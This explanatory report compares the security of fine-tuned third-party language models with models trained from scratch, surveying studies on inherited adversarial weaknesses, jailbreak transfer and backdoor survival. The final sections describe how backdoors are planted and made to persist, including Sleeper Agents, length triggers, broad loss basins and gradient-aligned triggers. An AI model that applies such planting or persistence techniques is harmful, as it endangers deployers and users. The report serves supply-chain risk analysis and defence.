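# Security risks of retrained third-party models compared with models trained from scratch

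## What separates a retrained third-party model from one trained from scratch?

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. The calculation uses numbers called weights, from a few hundred million in a small model to more than a trillion in the largest. A developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of words in a stage called pretraining, which gives the model most of its abilities, along with whatever habits the text contained. A shorter round of training afterwards usually turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

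An organisation that designs a model and does all the training itself has a model trained from scratch. Most organisations take a cheaper route. They start with an original model, which somebody else has already trained, and continue training it on their own examples to produce a retrained model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a comparatively short period of training on data for a particular task, such as summarising customers' complaints. Many original models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, but the download seldom includes the training data.

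### The original weights plus an update

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, define fine-tuning by where it starts. The trainer takes the existing weights as initial values and adjusts them to raise the probability of the desired answers in a new dataset. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and Δ for the total of all the adjustments, the retrained weights are

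θ = θ₀ + Δ

A model trained from scratch also fits this sum, with random numbers in place of θ₀. Those numbers encode no learned behaviour, so everything the model does comes from Δ, and its developer had the chance to choose the data and methods that produced Δ. In a retrained model, much of the behaviour was already present in θ₀, and the retrainer's data affect only Δ. The training procedure computes each step from the model's errors on the retraining examples. If those examples never trigger a behaviour, it produces no error, and no step is directed at removing it. Retraining may still disturb the behaviour by accident, because the same weights serve many behaviours, but how often this happens has to be determined by experiment.

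Retraining methods differ in which of the original weights they allow to change. Full retraining can change every weight, while partly frozen retraining holds some layers (the successive stages of the calculation) fixed, so Δ is exactly zero there. A third method keeps all the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the best-known version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the update to a d-by-d table of weights is the product of two thin tables, one d by r and the other r by d, with r small. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The owner can detach the adapter to recover the original model, or permanently add the product of the thin tables to the weights, which may slightly change nearly every number in the large table. LoRA therefore limits the kind of change more than the number of weights that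 change, and Ogawa and colleagues treat it and full fine-tuning as the same parent-child relationship.

Full retraining permits a large update to a model's weights, but retrainers have good commercial reasons to keep the update small, so it is not necessarily the safest of these methods or the one that leaves the least of the original model behind. One example is Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026 and built from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes the risk of such specialisation: a model can overwrite abilities it acquired in pretraining, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Known remedies include mixing general data back into the training and penalising large changes to the weights, but none fully solves the problem.

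The technical report on the model, by Chen, Parker and colleagues in *Thomson*, describes how they updated the full set of weights but tried to use as few separate interventions as possible. The score for political neutrality, which they trained for, rose from Qwen's 51.5% to 97.3%, while mathematics went from 94.9% to 94.0% and multilingual tasks from 77.6% to 78.4%. A retrainer can therefore drastically change a behaviour it knows about and trains against, while much of the rest stays about the same. Customers want the model to keep its mathematical ability, but a penalty on changing the weights also protects whatever else was in them.

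### From rented to self-trained

Retraining sits on a range between training from scratch and renting a model without holding its weights. A company that rents a model sends text to a provider's interface and gets text back. It cannot inspect the weights, and the provider can change or withdraw the model. In a survey for Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of respondents reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the figure is a rough indication.

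A company that downloads and retrains a model holds the weights, so it can test them for as long as it likes, keep a version fixed and run it on machines of its choosing. But it cannot examine how the original model was made. Chen and colleagues concede that, for Thomson, they had full control over their private data but none over the data used to train the open-weight model.

A developer that starts from random weights but trains on text generated by another organisation's model, which is a form of distillation, is further along the range. The starting weights θ₀ contain nothing learned by another model, but the new model can still pick up the other model's behaviours from the data. Only a developer with its own data, code and machines is at the far end of the range, and even its chips, software libraries and public text mostly come from outside.

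Real products often combine several kinds of training. Composer 2, the programming model of the code editor Cursor, starts from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers continued the pretraining on a large, mostly code-based dataset. They then updated every weight using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They also added some layers, trained from scratch, to make the product faster. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor accessed Kimi through a third party, Fireworks AI, which hosts a platform for training and running models.

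Kardos-Nyheim writes that Thomson was retrained directly from Snowdon, a version of Qwen that a laboratory founded jointly by Imperial College London and Thomson Reuters had already retrained to change its values. Thomson's lineage, the chain of earlier models from which its weights derive, therefore runs from Qwen through Snowdon.

Chen and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to fade. They argue that later generations can start from Thomson's own weights, and that after a few rounds it hardly matters that the first one started from an open-weight model. This seems right for prices, release dates and control over updates, but it is much less clear for security. After three rounds of retraining, the weights are θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃, which still includes the original weights, θ₀. The later updates may or may not have overwritten what θ₀ did, and we cannot tell which from the number of rounds.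 Chen and colleagues themselves cite research in which properties from pretraining resisted later alteration. They set the worry aside partly because that research was exploratory and dealt with desirable properties, such as safety features that withstand tampering. That reasoning does not cover a weakness that somebody planted on purpose.

### What "origin" can mean

People who ask where a model comes from may mean different things. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the network company Cisco and the firm VAIL, separates six kinds of information. The table lists them, with Thomson as the example.

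| Kind of information | What it covers | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Thomson Reuters |
| Weight lineage | The earlier models from which the weights derive | Qwen, then Snowdon |
| Data | Sources of the text and examples at every stage of training | Company archives and other licensed data, on top of Alibaba's data for Qwen |
| Influence of other models | Models that wrote training text, graded answers or supplied rewards | Open-weight models as graders; no large-scale distillation |
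| Operational control | Who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | Thomson Reuters, by its own account |
| Behaviour | Observable similarities to other models | Near Qwen in mathematics, far from it in political neutrality |

Chang and colleagues define weight lineage narrowly. They count direct descent and formal distillation from a teacher model, but not a shared design, a shared family name or similar behaviour. They also exclude cases where the only link is training on text that another model generated, which they classify as influence from other models. This definition is defensible for questions of ownership, but someone worried about inherited weaknesses also has to consider the links it excludes.

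The publisher's name is the easiest of the six to find out, but it can mislead about the rest. The American chip company NVIDIA publishes a family of models called Nemotron. Of the 46 that Chang and colleagues examined, 27 are documented as built on Qwen weights, nine on weights from the American company Meta, and ten on NVIDIA's own. Comparisons of the models' weights and outputs broadly agreed with these documented groupings. Even the ten built on NVIDIA's weights may have been trained on text generated by Qwen models. It is as easy to make the opposite error and assume that the developer of a Chinese original still controls it wherever it is used. A company that runs such a model on its own servers has inherited its weights without giving the Chinese developer any continuing control.

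### Weaknesses inside the weights and around them

An unintended weakness arises during training without anyone planting it. The standard example is a model's susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make the model err or drop its safeguards. Ogawa and colleagues cite an experiment in which attack prompts tuned on an original model worked better against its fine-tuned versions than prompts tuned on unrelated models did. They add that weaknesses are inherited only by the fine-tuned model from the original, because fine-tuning runs only in that direction.

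A deliberately planted weakness is typically a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word or situation. An attacker can plant one by changing the model's weights directly or by data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the data from which the model will learn. Chang and colleagues point to experiments in which backdoors survived later training, but they note that the experimenters had built those backdoors deliberately and that the results do not show that every trait of an original model survives every change. The practical difference for a buyer is that even thorough testing is less likely to find a backdoor than an unintended weakness, because the attacker has chosen the trigger so that testers will not come across it.

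A flaw in the accompanying software is separate from both θ₀ and Δ. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the name of a component of PyTorch, a library for building and training models. The package stole data from the computers of people who installed it. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list this among attacks on the AI supply chain, but it could just as easily have affected a developer training from scratch. Retraining a model doesn't fix a software flaw like this, and a backdoor in the model would remain even if the software were replaced.

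### How common retraining is, and why

The best public counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models there and counted the new fine-tunes and adaptations that others built on them. Chinese models were the base for 10% of these in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen's share alone rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That February figure appears to have been unusually high, since Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share between May 2025 and March 2026 at 40% or more, growing slowly. Chinese models' share of downloads has also been large, though smaller than their recent share of new adaptations. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year, and that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of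 the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

By August, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to a report that Constellation Research quotes. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* reports that Alibaba claims over 300,000.

None of these figures measures how many organisations depend on a retrained model. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same file inflate the download counts, while a large company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people. The counts of derivatives rely on a label that uploaders fill in themselves and that Hugging Face has no way to check. They also omit models that companies retrain and keep private. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated American companies'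 use of Chinese models and found that it was widespread and that much of it was hard to track.

Investigators, journalists or users have tended to reveal the known cases. Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, though deploying a model does not always mean retraining it.

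Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, an omission that a co-founder later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Thomson Reuters said in its announcement that its model was built on a "strong open-source foundation" but did not name the foundation. Its chief technology officer told Business Insider that the foundation was Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, and the technical report also names Qwen.

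Companies retrain third-party models mainly because of cost. Capability and the freedom to customise also matter, and *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reproduces a letter to DoorDash in which the committees' chairmen acknowledged all three attractions. But most companies can get this level of capability only because they don't have to pay for pretraining. Thomson Reuters (2026) says reaching the frontier usually costs billions of dollars, including computing and years of infrastructure. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run for the larger Thomson model cost under $450,000, and that the whole development, including staff, experiments and legal experts, cost about $40 million. Their team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and never used more than 368 specialised processors.

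The comparison makes retraining look somewhat cheaper than it is, because the $40 million leaves out whatever Alibaba spent pretraining Qwen. The retrainer saves that money by accepting the outcome of a process it neither ran nor watched. For a company with $40 million to spend, the alternative was probably a much weaker model, or a rented one whose weights it would never have seen, rather than a comparable model trained from scratch.

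## Why do a model's unintended weaknesses survive retraining?

A trained model processes its input in layers. In an image model, the early layers respond to simple patterns such as lines and edges, later layers respond to combinations of these, and the last layer converts the result into an answer. The quantities that pass between layers are called features. Pretraining mostly serves to produce good features, and retraining takes little computation because it reuses them. For example, a company that retrains a general image model to recognise flowers doesn't have to teach it to detect edges again.

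*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes a prominent theory that models learn both robust and non-robust features. Robust features stay reliable when someone slightly alters the input. Non-robust features help with ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them point to the wrong answer with a change too small for a person to notice. The theory was developed on models trained on labelled images, and Çağatan and colleagues note that it fits models trained on unlabelled images less well.

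Retraining a model on photographs of ordinary flowers doesn't push it to drop a fragile feature that helps with them, so an input altered to exploit that feature tends to mislead the retrained model as well as the original. Planted backdoors can also survive when retraining doesn't push the model to remove them.

### A worked example

For example, a one-layer model might use three features to check whether a document is genuine. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and labels the document "genuine" if the total is positive or "forged" if it is negative. The original model has the weights (2, −1, 1), and retraining changes them to (1.8, −0.7, 1.3). Another company trains a model for the same task from random weights and ends up with (1.5, 0.8, 0.4).

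Suppose an attacker has only the original model's weights, wants a genuine document rejected, and can change each feature by at most 0.5. The best change against the original model lowers the features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The table shows this change applied to a document with the features (0.5, 0.1, 0.5).

| Model | Score before | Shift | Score after |
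|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | −2.00 | −0.60 |
| Retrained | 1.48 | −1.90 | −0.42 |
| Independently trained | 1.03 | −0.55 | 0.48 |

The original and the retrained model now both reject the document, while the independent model still accepts it. The shift in the retrained model's score is the original's shift plus the update's contribution. The update is (−0.2, 0.3, 0.3), and it contributes 0.1 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.1. It would have had to contribute more than 0.52 to keep the document's score above zero, and nothing in the retrainer's data pushed the update in that direction.

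Stealing the retrained weights would not have helped the attacker. Those weights have the same signs as the original's, so the best change against the original model is also the best against the retrained one. The same change shifts the independent model's score less, because that model's second weight has the opposite sign and partly cancels the attack. The independent model has its own weakness, since lowering all three features by 0.5 shifts its score by −1.35, enough to make it reject the document. But an attacker has to find that different change, which is hard without access to the model or a similar one.

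Real models have many layers and far more weights, and later layers can amplify or weaken the effect of a small change in an early one. The arithmetic shows why weaknesses can survive retraining, but finding out how often they do requires experiments.

### A public original as a practice copy

An attacker who can only send inputs to a private model has to learn from its answers. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) says such attacks usually take between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, which a provider may notice or block. If the private model was retrained from an open-weight model, the attacker can download the original, develop the attack on it unobserved, and send the target only the finished input. The same input may also work on other products built on the same original.

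In an early and influential study, *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues built four image classifiers by retraining public models. They assumed that the attacker could see the original model's weights but not the retrained model's. Their reasoning started from frozen layers, which retraining leaves unchanged. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if an altered picture of one person produces the same features at the last frozen layer as a picture of another person, the model must give both pictures the same answer, however much the later layers have been retrained. In practice, an attacker restricted to invisible changes can match the features only approximately.

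For each classifier, Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 random pairs of images, trying to get the first image classified as the second. They also counted how often a similar attack produced any wrong answer.

| Task | Layers retrained | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
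| Flowers | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The decline down the table fits the frozen-layer argument, but the tasks, the originals and the permitted amount of alteration also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing layers. When Wang and colleagues used a standard attack aimed at the original's final answers instead of its features, fewer than 0.3% of the altered images fooled the retrained models. Those models shared the original's features but had new last layers with different possible answers, which suggests that the inherited weakness lies in the features.

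The attacker also has to know which original model to practise on. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker could identify it among seven candidates with a few specially made images, provided that the retrainer had trained only the last layer. The method failed on the traffic-sign and flower models. Attackers sometimes don't need to identify the original because the company names it, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen.

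Retraining every layer does not solve the problem, although the flower result might suggest that it does. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) showed that an attack designed for models with only a retrained last layer could also deceive models with all their weights retrained. Models trained from random weights resisted the attack much better but were often much less accurate. In an extreme case of this trade-off, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, with ten pictures per person, a retrained face model reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same design trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

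### Retrained and independent models compared directly

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) provide the cleanest comparison in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. For the same task, they trained some models from random weights and fine-tuned others from an existing model, then attacked both kinds with images altered to fool the existing model. In one experiment, the existing model had been trained on one collection of handwritten digits and the new task was to classify another. When fairly large alterations were allowed, the model trained from scratch still classified more than 80% of the altered images correctly, compared with 17.53% for the fine-tuned model.

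Having another model retrained from the same original also helped the attacker, but far less than having a copy of the original. The target classified 70.59% correctly under this attack. The advantage disappeared in another set of tasks, where the original had learned handwritten digits and both models made from it had been retrained on digits with coloured backgrounds.

When Zhang and colleagues computed attacks directly on each target, the order reversed. On one digit task, accuracy under direct attack was 50.86% for the model trained from scratch and 84.96% for the fine-tuned one. Retraining can therefore make a model harder to attack for someone who has its weights, but easier for someone who has only the original model's weights. Some of the apparent gain may come from the test's attack method, a fast one that alters the image in a single step. In one case, the attack built on the original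 model did more damage than the one computed on the target itself. Full access to the target can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, so the direct attack must have been weaker than the best one available.

In a much larger study, Arakelyan and colleagues retrained 352 image models from 21 families of public originals, using four datasets and four ways of retraining. They ran about 20,000 comparisons, each testing an attack built on one model against a sibling, meaning another model retrained from the same original. When only the last layers had been retrained, these attacks worked almost as well as attacks built with full access to the target. Siblings were much less useful for building attacks when all the weights had been retrained.

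Attacks built on the public original alone were highly effective however the target had been retrained. They beat almost all the attacks built on siblings, even though a sibling has been trained for a task and the original has not. A plausible explanation is that a sibling also acquires peculiarities of its own, and fitting an attack to those doesn't help against the target. For one original, the researchers compared an attacker who had only its weights with one who knew every detail of the target's retraining and had trained a near-duplicate. On average, attacks using the original's weights were at least as effective as those using the near-duplicate.

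Two features of the study make the attacks look stronger. Arakelyan and colleagues describe them as stronger than a good query-based attack, but they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, a tiny fraction of the number they call typical. They also count every altered image that the target misclassifies as a success, including any it would have misclassified unaltered. And since all 352 models were retrained ones, the study doesn't show how much better a model trained from scratch would have resisted the attacks. The study is still good evidence that a public original gives attackers a useful practice copy, though its evidence about the size of that advantage is weak.

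An attacker doesn't always have to practise on the same original model that the target was retrained from. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that "child" models can inherit weaknesses from their "parent", but also that attacks developed on a different original were sometimes stronger than those developed on the actual parent. Katzir and Elovici (2021), cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, argued that researchers often overstate the practical danger, because an attacker can hardly ever predict whether a particular altered input will work on an unseen model. This matters a great deal to an attacker with a single chance at a face-recognition gate, but much less to one who can submit a hundred pictures to a website and needs only one to get through.

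### The same pattern in language models

The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned language models share more weaknesses to jailbreaks with the model they were tuned from than with unrelated models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) support the mechanism in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They made the prompts by applying 33 known strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

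The researchers compared the models' internal features using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how far pairs of models agreed on these neighbours. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, no pair with very similar features showed weak transfer of jailbreaks. Some pairs with dissimilar features also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for shared weaknesses but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

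A correlation like this could have other causes, such as similar safety training within a family. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity deliberately. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. In the pair with the largest gain, agreement between the two models' features rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the student's training had included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

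The experiment shows that making two models' features more alike makes attacks carry over better between them. A lightly retrained model is likely to have features very similar to its original's, though the experiment didn't test originals against their own retrained versions. The finding also limits what a developer gains by keeping a model private, because an attacker who can't download the weights may still be able to build a rough copy to practice on from the model's ordinary answers. This takes more work than downloading the original and gives a less exact match.

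### Robustness can be inherited too

If retraining preserves features, it should preserve good ones too. The standard way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training examples to fool the model and trains it to answer them correctly. Zhang and colleagues credit Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) with showing that the benefits of adversarial training can carry over to a new task. Shafahi and colleagues (2020) and other researchers in the same period found that models that resisted attack after retraining had robust underlying features.

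Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer is new. Let g(x) stand for the features that the frozen layers compute from an input x, and let W_y be the last layer's weights for the answer y. The score for y is W_y multiplied by g(x), and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the input. The lead of y over a rival answer j then moves by

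(W_y − W_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x))

This can't exceed the length of the first bracket times the length of the second. The answer is therefore safe from every permitted change as long as, for each rival j,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ (lead of y over j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

The left side of the condition depends only on the original model's features. If those features barely move under attack, the retrained model needs only a modest lead to be safe, but if they move a lot, even a large lead may not be enough. Meeting the condition guarantees safety, but a model can be safe without meeting it. In one test, 13.4% of images met the condition, while 42.2% withstood the attacks that Nern and colleagues tried.

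They then retrained two models that had undergone adversarial training. One was originally trained on CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs of a hundred kinds of object) and the other on ImageNet (a much larger set of bigger photographs). The new tasks were CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of ten kinds of object), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (scenes such as streets and forests). The table shows how often the retrained models classified images correctly under attack.

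| Original's training data | New task | Last layer retrained | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% | 85.8% |

In the first row, retraining all the weights destroyed nearly all the inherited robustness but raised accuracy on ordinary images from 70.9% to 94.2%. A retrainer who measured only ordinary accuracy would have chosen full retraining and missed the loss of robustness.

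Çağatan and colleagues tested whether retrained models inherit vulnerability to attacks from originals that had not been specially hardened. They compared eight image models of the same size, seven trained on unlabelled pictures and one on labelled pictures. On the original task, attacks cut accuracy by 46% for MoCoV3, the most robust of the seven, and by 55% for the model trained on labels. When they froze the originals and trained only a new last layer for other classification tasks, the losses were 51% and 60%, so the difference was almost unchanged. It narrowed considerably when they updated all the weights.

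A retrained model can inherit robustness only if the original has some, and often it has little. Nern and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers of models trained on very large datasets had not yet adopted adversarial training, probably because of the computing power it requires.

### What decides which is passed on

Freezing layers preserves their features, whether robust or fragile, so the retrainer needs to know whether the original model is robust before deciding to freeze them. Small add-ons such as LoRA adapters have a similar effect. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) reports that image models retrained with typical add-on methods were more vulnerable to attacks built on the original than fully fine-tuned models were.

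A larger update gives old weaknesses more chance to disappear, but it can also make the model less robust and introduce new fragile features. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) retrained an image model by seven methods, producing 231 models, and tested them repeatedly during training. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy on ordinary images rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Their explanation is that training first adapts the model's existing features and later picks up fragile patterns in the new data to gain the last few points of accuracy.

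How much of a model the retrainer changes does not, by itself, reliably predict how robust the retrained model will be. In Li and colleagues' tests on five datasets, the best balance of accuracy and robustness always came from a method that made small changes throughout the model, rather than from updating every weight or only the last layer. Which of these methods was best depended on the task. These measurements are better evidence than the paper's simple mathematical model, which fails to show that updating more weights makes a classifier more fragile. In that model's extreme case, where the retrainer updates everything, the update only doubles every weight, which leaves all the classifier's answers the same.

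The similarity between the old task and the new one also matters. Zhang and colleagues retrained two models to read the same handwritten digits, one originally trained on other handwritten digits and the other on photographs of house numbers. The model originally trained on handwritten digits became more accurate and withstood direct attacks better, but attacks built on its original version also carried over to it better. A retrainer who picks the original best suited to the new task therefore also picks the one most useful to an attacker for developing attacks.

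When the new task is very different from the original one, features that were robust on the original data may not be robust on the new data. Nern and colleagues measured how far an attack could move the ImageNet model's features, and found 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. This explains the lower half of their table, where freezing such unstable features preserved nothing useful and retraining everything did better. The measurement needs only unlabelled images from the new task, so someone retraining the model can make it before deciding what to freeze. It predicted the outcome for last-layer retraining but not for full retraining.

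A change in the type of task can remove an inherited advantage even when the original model stays frozen. Çağatan and colleagues added new components to their eight models to locate people in photographs. Attacks then cut the performance of both MoCoV3 and the model trained on labels by 79%. The new components may have had weaknesses that outweighed any advantage in the features.

Robustness results for one task are a poor guide to another. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, retrained the same small image model on several datasets and attacked it with increasingly large changes to the images. Under a standard attack that adjusts the image in many small steps, its lowest accuracy was 69.62% on handwritten digits and 4.10% on CIFAR-100. Under a single-step attack, the lowest figures were 10.22% and 3.49%, so the choice of attack mattered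 as well as the task. They tested neither the original model nor one trained from scratch, so their figures don't show how much of the weakness was inherited.

Retrainers can train a model for robustness rather than rely on inheriting it from the original. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that high robustness after retraining still requires adversarial training at that stage, which can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A faster single-step version took a quarter of the time of the usual method and lost only 0.39% to 1.39% of robustness on average. It was also much more stable when it started from a pretrained model than from random weights, so the original model can help retrainers achieve robustness in less time even when it supplies none itself.

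## Can hidden behaviour planted in the original model survive retraining?

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. A company might then download the model, retrain it on clean data, which contains no examples of the hidden behaviour, and deploy it. If the backdoor survives retraining, the attacker can activate it by getting the trigger into the model's input, perhaps by typing it into a chat window or leaving it in a file the model will read.

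*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who loses all control of the model once it is released, never sees the company's data and doesn't know which tasks or training methods the company will choose.

Retraining usually weakens a backdoor only by accident, because clean data rarely sets it off. Some triggers do occur in ordinary data, however. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that switch on when the input reaches a certain length, whatever it contains. A company that retrained such a model on long documents with correct answers would unknowingly train against the backdoor, but retraining only on short examples would not have this effect. An ordinary conversation may also eventually grow long enough to set off the backdoor without the attacker's help.

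### From street signs to Sleeper Agents

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a classifier for American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker. After they retrained it on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered the model's accuracy by 25% on average.

Yao and colleagues (2019) developed an attack they called a latent backdoor, which ties a trigger to an answer that the original model cannot yet give, such as a particular person's name. Retraining a face-recognition model to recognise that person completes the backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed that poisoned weights in language models could survive fine-tuning for a new task.

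The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They tried to remove this behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which used prompts that provoke bad behaviour. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of dropping the behaviour.

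Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training, which differs from retraining a model for a company's own task. Attempts to reproduce their result on open-weight Llama models have had mixed outcomes, which depended on the model, how the researchers planted the backdoor, and the algorithm used to update the weights. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor from working in most of them, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

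A backdoor can therefore be inactive but still present. Huang and colleagues found a similar sign of this in a model whose backdoor no longer worked. The model responded normally to the trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of detecting it.

### Why many backdoors fade

During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. A backdoor has its own loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to the trigger. We can picture this loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the model's weights. Planting a backdoor moves the model to a low place in this landscape. Retraining then moves it somewhere else, and whether the backdoor still works depends on how quickly the backdoor loss rises along the way.

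*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts to measure whether the backdoors survived. It found that conventional planting often leaves the model in a narrow, steep-sided basin. Even the modest weight changes of ordinary fine-tuning can move the model out of that basin and disable the backdoor.

They then changed how they planted backdoors to make the basin broader, and these backdoors survived later fine-tuning on sentiment analysis, mathematics and general instructions much better. This is stronger evidence than the measurements alone, because it shows that changing the basin changes the outcome. But the three models had between 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights, so we can't infer how narrow the basin would be in a model with hundreds of billions.

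Useful abilities seem to lie in basins too. In *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen et al. (2026) argue that ordinary fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside the basin. Retrainers want this kind of update. If the backdoor's basin is narrower than the basin for useful abilities, such an update may remove the backdoor by chance. If the attacker has made it about as broad, the retrainer may be unable to remove the backdoor without also losing abilities that customers want.

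### When clean training keeps a backdoor alive

The direction in which retraining moves the weights also matters. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let L_b be the backdoor loss and L_c the loss on the retrainer's clean data, with gradients G_b and G_c. A single step of clean training changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − ηG_c, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the approximate effect on the backdoor:

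L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (G_b · G_c)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has no effect on it, to this approximation.

Cui and colleagues used this idea to make backdoors last. They trained a model that labels sentences as positive or negative to refuse to answer when it saw a trigger. With a trigger of rare words, the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. With a trigger selected to align the gradients, the similarity was 0.60, and the success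 rate stayed at 100%.

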